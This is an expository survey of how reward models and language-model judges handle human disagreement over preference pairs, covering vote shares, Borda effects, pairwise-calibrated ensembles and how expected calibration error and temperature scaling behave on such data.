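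With so few votes per pair, even a model that knew every true vote share would have an AUROC below 1. For example, suppose half the pairs in a dataset have true vote shares of 60:40 and half 95:5, and a pair counts as diverging if its four votes are not unanimous. The model would reach only 0.83, because some 60:40 pairs get unanimous votes and some 95:5 pairs get a dissenter. The score of 0.615 is therefore closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, though it still leaves many diverging pairs undetected.

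### Language models as judges

Many developers ask a language model to compare two responses instead of using a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model as a judge, using the prompt from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. The prompt allows the judge to declare a tie. The table shows the share of pairs on which the judge named a winner.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
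| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. It declared ties on more than half of the pairs that annotators called ties, so a general unwillingness to declare ties doesn't explain this result. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed overall, but not when they disagreed most strongly.

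A judge isn't necessarily wrong to pick a winner when annotators are divided on a pair. But if it consistently favours one side of a recurring disagreement, it will penalise every model built to take the other side.

Zhang and colleagues found several such leanings. On diverging MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, one that suggested professional help won 77% of the time, while one that plainly stated it could not comply lost 71% of the time. On vague prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify.

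Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by a language-model judge. They used their rating classifier to rank the prompts by how divisive the responses were likely to be, and read the top 50. In 21 of these, one response complied and another refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six cases, a model responded to a vague prompt by asking for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them. They propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

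The WildBench counts are small and come from prompts the classifier selected, so they show that the bias exists but not how often it affects scores. Developers have since replaced many of the 2024 judges and reward models. Newer models may handle these pairs differently, so the old percentages shouldn't be applied to them without a new test.

### Training with estimated votes

Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so a developer who wants to train on disagreement has to estimate it. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used a language model for this. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and turned the split into a number $m$ between 0 and 1. A 5:5 split gives 0, a 7:3 split gives 0.4 and a unanimous vote gives 1. They then changed the reward model's loss to

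$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)$$

On a unanimous pair, the winner must now lead by one more point to reach the same loss as before. On an evenly split pair, the loss is unchanged. The method therefore separates clear pairs from contested ones by widening the margins on clear pairs, without directly narrowing those on contested pairs.

For testing, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs from six datasets. The ordinary reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable answers.

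Some of that gap in correlation would appear even if the model were equally good on both kinds of prompt. On prompts with one correct answer, the true vote shares tend to lie near 0 or 1, and that wide spread raises the correlation. The average error is a fairer comparison, and it was also worse on open-ended prompts (0.26 against 0.16). The new loss raised the correlation on open-ended prompts from 0.57 to 0.63 and reduced the error to 0.23, but barely changed results on prompts with one correct answer.

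These are modest gains on 106 open-ended pairs, and the correlation fell on two of the six datasets. The test compares the model with three people's guesses about public opinion instead of actual votes. Differences among ten answers from one language model can reflect its inconsistency, which need not match the way people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves say there is mixed evidence that language models can stand in for varied human preferences.

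### A variance model with anchors

A more recent approach starts from a flaw in models that learn variances from pairwise votes alone. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so the votes can't determine how large the variances should be. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using cut-offs for ties and significant preferences, because doubling the means and standard deviations would then change the predicted share of ties. But this solution doesn't work for the many datasets that record only the winner.

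Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with two extra labels for each response. The labels record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, in effect sorting responses into bad, normal and good. If a response has mean reward $r$ and standard deviation $s$, the chance that it exceeds threshold $k$ is

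$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two thresholds give two equations, which is enough to solve for $r$ and $s$. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

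Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, using vote shares as soft labels. The extra labels came from an existing Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 judges. They tested the models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref. The Brier score is the average squared error, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

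| Training method | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| Mean and variance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |

The anchored model was clearly best on RewardBench, but the plain Bradley-Terry model with soft labels did slightly better on both measures on PPE-P. When trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored model beat the soft-label model on both benchmarks, with Brier scores of 0.141 against 0.169 on RewardBench and 0.246 against 0.267 on PPE-P.

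Majority labels improved both RewardBench scores for the model trained on MultiPref, but on PPE-P they gave it a worse Brier score than always predicting 50% would. One would expect this if RewardBench consists mostly of clear pairs, where confident predictions score well, and PPE-P contains many contested ones. The HelpSteer3 results fit this explanation only partly, because majority labels worsened that model's Brier score on both benchmarks.

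It's hard to tell how much of the anchored model's advantage comes from modelling variance, because it was also trained on quality labels from a strong external model, which the other methods in the table didn't use. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels might have closed much of the gap. The labels were made by cutting a single score at fixed thresholds, so they don't record how people's opinions of a response vary, although the mathematical argument requires labels that reflect the same variation as the votes.

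Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a small language model and to choose among its responses, and measured quality with a larger reward model. The anchored models did best in both uses. Selection also improved when they ranked responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalizes uncertainty, instead of by the mean. This supports using variance to guard against errors in the reward model, but scores from a single larger reward model can't show whether the variance matches human disagreement. RewardBench and PPE-P can't show this either if each pair has only one recorded winner.

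*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes a more direct test, using the individual HelpSteer2 ratings that Zhang and colleagues released. Its reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent a response that many people rate 5 and many others rate 1. The model predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed more strongly. However, with only three to five ratings per response, a second peak in the human data may come from a single annotator.

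## What the correct answer to a contested pair is

A benchmark can only score a prediction against a target, and a contested pair has several possible targets. Two examples from datasets Zhang and colleagues studied show why no single target suits every pair. In HelpSteer2, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. In MultiPref, a user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One response includes the line "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays", and the other "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing".

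Suppose the other mathematical answer is correct, but 60% of people prefer the sieve answer because it sounds confident. Suppose 60% also prefer the kitchen-bramble poem. Four possible targets then give these results:

| Target | Algorithm pair | Poem pair |
|---|---|---|
| Majority winner | The sieve answer | The kitchen-bramble poem |
| Probability of being correct | Close to 0 for the sieve answer | Undefined |
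| Vote share | 60% for the sieve answer | 60% for the kitchen-bramble poem |
| No target | Pair removed | Pair removed |

The vote share describes everything there is to predict about the poems, but scoring against it on the algorithms rewards a model for predicting a common mistake. That is useful to someone studying what people choose, but not to someone who wants a chatbot to get mathematics right. Correctness determines the right answer for the algorithm pair but doesn't apply to the poems.

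### One truth and noisy votes

The best argument for treating the majority winner as correct is that there is one right answer and annotators sometimes miss it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual assumption behind reward modelling, where annotators are treated as interchangeable and conflicting votes as noisy observations of a common truth. If each annotator independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Keeping the split in votes would then only preserve the noise. The survey notes that methods built on this assumption have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

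But even if there is one truth, majority vote isn't always the best way to find it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) cites a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene as an early example of estimating the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first disagrees with the other two, the first is right with probability 0.8, so the label should follow the first annotator. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that such methods depend on an assumed model of the annotators' noise, and recommends soft labels where disagreement can be legitimate.

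The poem pair doesn't fit any such noise model, since someone who prefers the mumbling pot hasn't made a mistake. The algorithm pair has a right answer, but the majority misses it, so a larger panel would make the wrong label more likely.

### Correctness as the target

For factual pairs, a benchmark can have models estimate the probability that a response is correct. Zhang and colleagues note that people's judgments of correctness agree almost perfectly with their judgments of overall quality, but that errors can be hard to detect. A split vote on the algorithm pair may therefore reflect only who noticed the error. The right answer is still 0 or 1, and a prediction of 70% reflects the model's lack of knowledge.

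This probability can differ greatly from the vote share. If three of five annotators choose a response, and each is independently right 70% of the time, the response is correct with probability 0.7. If 60 of 100 such annotators choose it, it is almost certainly correct, although the vote share is 60% in both cases. But this calculation fails when many people share a misconception, so the label has to come from something other than votes, such as a proof or a program that checks the answer. RewardBench 2 mostly takes this approach.

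When two responses are both right, correctness can't determine which is better. One MultiPref user asked what "Schrodinger's cat" means. One response mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other gave a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement over which was better to complexity rather than error. People can also agree that a response contains a slip but disagree about how much it matters.

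### The share as a fact about people

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts keep disagreeing, their disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in what they are labelling, and that the distribution of their votes is then a better target than any single vote. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models that judge pairs of responses. They say an ideal judge should distinguish a 50:50 dispute from an 80:20 preference, and both from an objectively certain case.

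Li and colleagues trained two open models to state the probability that a person would prefer the second response. For one of them, Gemma-2-9B, the average squared distance from the vote share was 0.116 when they read the probability from the untrained model's outputs, and 0.076 after their best training method. Agreement with the majority also rose, from 81% to 87%, so training on the vote share didn't make the model worse at picking winners. However, rescaling the untrained model's confidence with a single number already reduced the error to 0.084. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, so the experiment shows that one model can learn the distribution of another model's votes, but not that this distribution matches human opinion.

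A closer match to annotators on contested pairs isn't enough on its own to show that a model has improved. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, found that soft-label training brought models closer to the annotators where the annotators disagreed and further from them where they agreed. This pattern is consistent with the training moving predictions towards the middle. On a benchmark made up only of contested pairs, that shift would appear as an improvement.

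### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues made the fullest case for the vote share in their 2025 work on pairwise calibration. They replace the single reward model with an ensemble of $k$ models. Each member votes for the response it scores higher, and its vote has a weight $\alpha_j$. The weights add up to 1, so the ensemble's predicted share for response A over response B is

$$\hat p = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

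where the bracketed term is 1 if member $j$ prefers A and 0 if not. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$ over all pairs is at most ε, where $p$ is the true share.

This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose the first response has a true share of 90% on half the pairs and 30% on the other half. A model that always predicts 60% is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because people choose the first response 60% of the time overall. But its prediction is off by 30 points on every pair, which gives a pairwise error of 0.09.

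A pairwise-calibrated ensemble doesn't need one member for every person. Halpern and colleagues prove that some ensemble with on the order of 1/ε members always reaches an error of ε. To see why, draw $k$ people at random and give each ensemble member the preferences of one of them. On a pair with true share $p$, the ensemble's share is the result of a poll of $k$ people, so its expected squared error is

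$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

The mean squared error over all pairs is therefore at most $1/(4k)$ when averaged over possible draws of $k$ members, so at least one draw has an error that low. For a population of any size, 25 members are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points, and seven are enough for a typical miss of 20 points.

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it, since they never see anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is intractable in general (NP-hard), even with a single prompt and known vote shares.

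They also prove that an ensemble can drop extreme members with a limited increase in error. But a member counts as extreme only if it disagrees with the population at least twice as often as the best possible reward model does, plus a margin. If even the best model disagrees with a third of all votes, the theorem can't guarantee a lower error than always predicting 50%. The theorem therefore helps least on the populations where extreme members would be the biggest concern.

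### The experiment with eight reward models

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training the first reward model on the observed vote shares. They then train each new model on the remaining error and readjust all the weights after adding it. They built ensembles of eight models, starting from Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit post summaries and PersonalLLM.

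The baseline is an ideal single model that always votes for the majority's choice. Its squared error on a pair is $\min(p^2, (1-p)^2)$, the lowest possible for a single model that casts an all-or-nothing vote. Ensembles of two to four models had lower error than this on all four datasets, on prompts they hadn't trained on. The gains tapered off at around six models.

The floor applies only to all-or-nothing votes, not to a single model that outputs probabilities. The first member of each ensemble could have provided probabilities, because its training fits the logistic function of its margin to the observed share. But the evaluation counts only which response that member scored higher, so the experiment doesn't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one model that outputs probabilities.

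A developer can also train a separate chatbot on each member of an ensemble. A system could then show several answers side by side, let users choose the chatbot that suits them, or pick one at random according to the weights. To check that the members differ, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings did differ, but the differences in their examples are mild and fall short of representing different values. For the prompt "Is the bible based upon facts?", the first five members all chose cautious, neutral answers that varied mainly in tone and length.

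An ensemble can also match the population's split on every pair and still be wrong about which response people like best. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits 50:50, but B is the favourite of a third of the population.

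Halpern and colleagues add that pairwise calibration may not be appropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They also warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that answers that seem neutral can be slanted. This caveat is about what a chatbot should say, so a reward model could still correctly predict that people split 55:45 over two essays on abortion, even if the developer doesn't want the chatbot to write either.

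### Hidden context and the Borda count

Collecting the right vote shares doesn't guarantee that an ordinary reward model will learn them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, since developers usually pool votes anonymously. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes a response gets against the alternatives.

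Suppose a user asks for a bean recipe and there are three responses: a recipe in verse (A), a plain recipe (B) and a plain recipe without quantities (C). The population has three groups:

- 60% rank them A, B, C.
- 30% rank them B, C, A.
- 10% rank them C, B, A.

The verse recipe beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it is the majority winner. But its average share is 60%, while the plain recipe's is 65%, because it gets 40% against A and 90% against C. The plain recipe therefore has the highest Borda count and gets the highest reward. The vote shares are from a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them gives these predictions:

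| Comparison | True vote share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

The model predicts the wrong winner between A and B, even though it had exact vote shares for every pair, because the three shares don't fit its formula. Under the formula, odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 13.5 to 1 for A over C. That would give A 93% of the votes against C, but its true share is 60%. The best fit makes each response's average predicted share equal its average true share, which puts the rewards in Borda order.

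An ensemble can do better here, because three members that each rank the recipes as one of the three groups does, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, reproduce every share exactly. If a model reads both responses together and outputs a probability, like Li and colleagues' judges, its probabilities also don't have to fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when the true shares fit the formula, the response with the highest reward also beats every other response in a majority vote. When they don't fit, the highest-reward response and the majority winner can differ, even in a very small population. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours, and red wins the Borda count although three of the five put blue first.

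Choosing the plain recipe isn't obviously a mistake, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank the verse recipe last. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, and they report the standard criticism that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. A developer might want that outcome, but ordinary training produces it without anyone choosing it.

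The Borda count has other known weaknesses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions that adding similar options can change the winner. Without C, the verse recipe would get a higher reward than B, so adding a bad third recipe changes which of the other two ranks first. Adding near-copies of C increases B's lead, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

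Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone who likes the verse recipe best claimed to prefer C to B, the plain recipe's average share would fall to 35% and the verse recipe would win.

Training on majority labels avoids some of these problems. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, it produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, so the verse recipe comes first. But majority labels discard the vote shares. Another option is to change the weights in the Bradley-Terry loss. Hollender and Kraiczy did this to enforce agreement with pairwise majorities, as described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

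The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score, while a real reward model has to generalise from a few comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on real data from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and the reward model's input didn't include which criterion they had used. The researchers then tested the model on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness. This shows that pooling votes based on different criteria can produce a compromise that matches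 neither criterion, although it doesn't test the Borda ranking itself.

### Whose votes form the share

A vote share describes a particular population. Li and colleagues explicitly define the target as the probability that a person drawn from a chosen population prefers a response. MultiPref instead combines votes from two crowdworkers and two experts per pair. If 80% of crowdworkers but only 30% of experts prefer a response, the expected share is 55%, which describes neither group. In PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models, so an ensemble that matches them has learned how other reward models disagree.

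The make-up of the panel can change which answer the majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 10% of high-income customers and 95% of low-income customers want it. If 80% of customers are high-income, 27% of all customers want the information. If the two groups are the same size, a majority of 52.5% wants it.

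Changing the panel wouldn't solve the other problem in this example, which is that the information matters far more to the students who need it. Votes record which response people prefer, but not how much they would gain or lose. Suppose response B makes half the population better off by 3 units and the other half worse off by 1. In another population, it makes half better off by 1 and half worse off by 3. Votes split 50:50 in both populations, even though B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer who wants to maximise average benefit needs other information, such as ratings of how much each response helped.

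### Removing contested pairs

A benchmark can avoid choosing between these targets by leaving out contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues propose this for general capability tests that use a language model as the judge. They mainly want to be fair to developers who apply a consistent policy when people disagree, such as refusing whenever any user would consider an answer unsafe. A judge that favors a different policy can give these developers' chatbots lower scores even if they are no less capable.

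Finding such prompts doesn't require new votes. Zhang and colleagues used their rating classifier to flag 50 WildBench prompts, about 5% of the benchmark. They ranked the prompts by averaging the classifier's results over responses from the five highest-scoring language models on WildBench. They suggest that benchmark authors examine the flagged prompts and remove the divisive ones.

The method would probably miss most divisive prompts. Suppose 15% of prompts are divisive and the classifier detects them as well as it did on HelpSteer2, where its AUROC was 0.648. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for divisive and other prompts, removing the highest-scoring 5% of prompts would eliminate only about one in nine divisive prompts. Averaging over five responses may improve on this, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many divisive prompts remained.

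Removing every pair on which people disagree would also remove the algorithm pair, which has a correct answer. Factual questions that mislead many annotators are among the most useful for a capability test, so they should stay in, with labels that have been checked. The poem pair can be left out of a test of general ability, but it has to stay in a test of how well reward models predict preferences, because developers will use those models to score poems, and a benchmark without such pairs can't detect margins that are too large.

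## Measuring calibration on preference pairs

The usual check for margins that are too large is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a model's probabilities with how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a reward model makes these predictions for ten pairs, and one person votes on each pair:

| Pair | Probability given to the first response | Voter's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | First |
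| 2 | 10% | Second |
| 3 | 90% | Second |
| 4 | 85% | First |
| 5 | 20% | First |
| 6 | 30% | Second |
| 7 | 70% | Second |
| 8 | 65% | First |
| 9 | 40% | First |
| 10 | 45% | Second |

The model gives the voter's choice the higher probability on six of the ten pairs, so its accuracy is 60%. To compute ECE, we sort the predictions into bins, here four of equal width. In each bin, we take the gap between the average prediction and the share of voters who chose the first response. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

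| Bin | Pairs | Average prediction | Chose the first response | Gap (points) | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 2, 5 | 15% | 50% | 35 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| 25–50% | 6, 9, 10 | 38.3% | 33.3% | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 50–75% | 7, 8 | 67.5% | 50% | 17.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 75–100% | 1, 3, 4 | 90% | 66.7% | 23.3 | 0.3 | 7.0 |

The total is 19%. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, the formula is

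$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|f_m - \bar q_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\bar q_m$ is their average and $f_m$ is the observed frequency. A reliability diagram plots $f_m$ against $\bar q_m$. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident model's points are too low on the right and too high on the left.

### The order of the two responses

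The 19% depends on which response comes first in each pair, which is arbitrary. Many preference datasets list the winner first. If these ten pairs were listed that way, every voter would have chosen the first response, and the model's probabilities would be 95%, 90%, 10%, 85%, 20%, 70%, 30%, 65%, 40% and 55%. The observed frequency in every bin would be 100%, so each bin's gap would be 100% minus its average prediction. ECE would then equal 100% minus the average probability given to the winner, regardless of the bins. For these pairs it would be 44%.

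Scoring by the average probability given to the winner rewarded exaggeration on the 60:40 pair earlier, so ECE computed this way rewards it too.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) describe a version of this problem that arises when the observed frequency is the share of correct predictions. Every prediction above 50% for the winner is correct by definition and every prediction below 50% is wrong, so only predictions of 0 or 1 can have zero error. To fix this, they include each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. Pair 3 then appears once as a 90% prediction that failed and once as a 10% prediction that came true.

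This symmetrised version of the ten pairs has an ECE of 16%. The top bin holds five predictions that average 88%, and 60% of them came true. The 50–75% bin holds five that average 64%, and 60% of them came true. The two lower bins mirror these, so the four gaps are 28, 4, 4 and 28 points.

An older method compares the model's probability for the response it rates more likely with how often the voter chose that response. It also gives 16%, and Shen and colleagues note that the two methods produce the same overall error. They prefer symmetrisation because it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, although the lower half of the diagram is the upper half rotated. Symmetrisation doubles the rows without adding evidence, so error bars should still reflect ten votes, not twenty.

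The two methods agree only if the bins are symmetric around 50% and have a boundary there. With five equal bins, the middle bin runs from 40% to 60% and contains both orders of every pair whose prediction falls in that range. Its average prediction and observed frequency are therefore both exactly 50%, however people voted. For the same reason, every model has zero calibration error on symmetrised pairs if there is only one bin.

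When a reward model scores each response separately, its prediction for the reversed order is 100% minus its prediction for the original order. A language-model judge that reads both responses together may favour whichever comes first, so evaluators have to run it in both orders. If it gives the first response a 70% probability in each order, its two predictions contradict each other, and subtracting from 100% would hide the contradiction.

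Not all papers symmetrise yet. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses symmetrisation for all its calibration measures, including those for confidence bounds. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), however, the preferred item always comes second and every label is 1, so the reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range. If the researchers compared predictions directly with those labels, the methods with the lowest reported error may simply have had larger margins in favour of the preferred item.

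### Zero error without knowledge

A reward model that gives every response the same score always predicts 50%. On symmetrised pairs, exactly half the labels are 1, so this model has zero ECE despite having learned nothing. Shen and colleagues point out that any model can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average label.

Even a model that picks every winner can have zero ECE without distinguishing contested pairs from clear ones. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset split 60:40 and half split 95:5. One model predicts 60% and 95% for the more popular responses, while another predicts 77.5% for the more popular response in every pair. With enough votes, both have zero ECE and the highest possible accuracy, but only the first model's predictions show which pairs are contested. The first model gets a better Brier score because that score depends on resolution as well as calibration.

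The choice of bins also affects the ECE. With ten equal bins instead of four, and with predictions on a boundary placed in the upper bin, the symmetrised ECE of the ten example pairs rises from 16% to 21%. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfidence on some pairs cancels out underconfidence on others. Narrow bins contain fewer votes, so chance alone creates gaps. If a model correctly gives a 70% chance to each of 50 pairs in a bin, the observed frequency will differ from 70% by about 5 points on average, compared with about 1.6 points for 500 pairs. Two published ECEs are therefore hard to compare unless the bins and sample sizes are similar.

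### Temperature scaling

Much of a model's calibration error can disappear without any change in which responses it prefers. Temperature scaling divides every margin $m$ by the same positive number $T$ before converting it into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(m / T)$$

A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. Dividing the margins in the ten-pair example by 3 lowers the symmetrised ECE with four bins from 16% to about 1% and leaves accuracy at 60%.

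Developers choose $T$ using labelled examples that the model did not train on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling to be the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), deep classifiers are commonly overconfident, so the best temperature is usually above 1.

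Like any rescaling, it can't improve resolution. If a model gives 90% to the favourite in both a 60:40 pair and a 95:5 pair, both predictions will move to the same new value.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) measured how far temperature scaling brings a model's predictions towards human votes. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used about 1,500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, each with 100 votes. Temperature scaling reduced a classifier's ECE from 14% to 3% and left its accuracy at 74%. But the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, there were fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly exact ones.

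To estimate how low the error could be, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used their shares as predictions. These predictions had far lower errors than the classifier's, with or without scaling. So the classifier's remaining error wasn't mainly due to noise in the human votes, and its ECE of 3% didn't reflect that error.

### Majority labels and single votes

Baan and colleagues also tested an oracle that predicted the observed vote shares exactly. Following common practice, they checked its predictions against the majority label. Its ECE was 25%, worse than the unscaled classifier's 14%. The oracle always picked the majority's choice, so it was right 100% of the time, but its average confidence was 75%. Scoring against majority labels therefore penalises correct vote shares under ECE, as it does under squared error.

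Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using ECE where people disagree and instead compare predictions with vote shares item by item, much as pairwise calibration does. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps ECE but replaces the majority label with one drawn at random from the annotators' distribution. Across many pairs with a 60:40 vote split, about 60% of the drawn labels favor the more popular response, so a prediction of 60% has almost no error. This change removes the penalty for predicting the vote shares correctly, and it suits datasets with only one vote per pair. ECE still can't detect a model that always predicts the average, so it is good to report proper scoring rules alongside it, as the paper does.

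### Why noisier labels produced lower error

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four preference datasets after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. Models trained on UltraFeedback with 30% of the labels flipped kept 93–95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Calibration error on RewardBench fell from 18.3% to 8.6%, which, taken at face value, means that flipping labels improved calibration.

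The explanation lies in what flipping does to the probabilities that a model learns. Suppose the first response wins a share $p$ of the original labels on some kind of pair. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are then flipped, its new share is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a response that was preferred 95% of the time is labelled as preferred 68% of the time, and a 60% preference becomes 54%. The same response is still preferred more often, so a model with enough data can still learn which one to favour. But its margins shrink, and Shen and colleagues found that predictions clustered around 50% as they added noise.

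The fall in ECE suggests that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench. Suppose it gave 90% to its preferred response on some pairs and was right on 70% of them. A model that fits the noisy labels would give those same responses 66%, which cuts the gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 points to 4. The noise has much the same effect as a temperature above 1. If the original model had been well calibrated on the benchmark, the same noise would have made it underconfident and raised its ECE.

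As the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, the labels carry less and less information about which response is better. A model trained on them moves towards predicting 50% for every pair, and its ECE on symmetrised pairs falls towards zero. Shen and colleagues recommend that creators of new datasets report the calibration error of reward models trained on those datasets. Reported alone, that figure could make a carelessly labelled dataset look better than an accurately labelled one.

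### Calibration results from 2026

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a large improvement for a reward model that predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. A second version also learned from labels that rated responses as bad, normal or good. The results list the baseline only as Qwen-2.5-32B, the name of an open language model.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE on RewardBench |
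|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

These figures probably don't measure calibration on pairs. To compute them, the researchers grouped the nine ratings into the three quality levels and compared the predictions with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The accuracies also differ from the models' usual RewardBench scores, which were 91.3% without training on the quality labels and 88.9% with it. So the extra training, which used the same categories as the test, greatly improved calibration on quality levels but slightly reduced the model's ability to pick the better response.

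The best model's lower ECE may reflect higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If all three models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence would equal their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 96%, 92% and 96%. The best model would then have been about as confident as the baseline.

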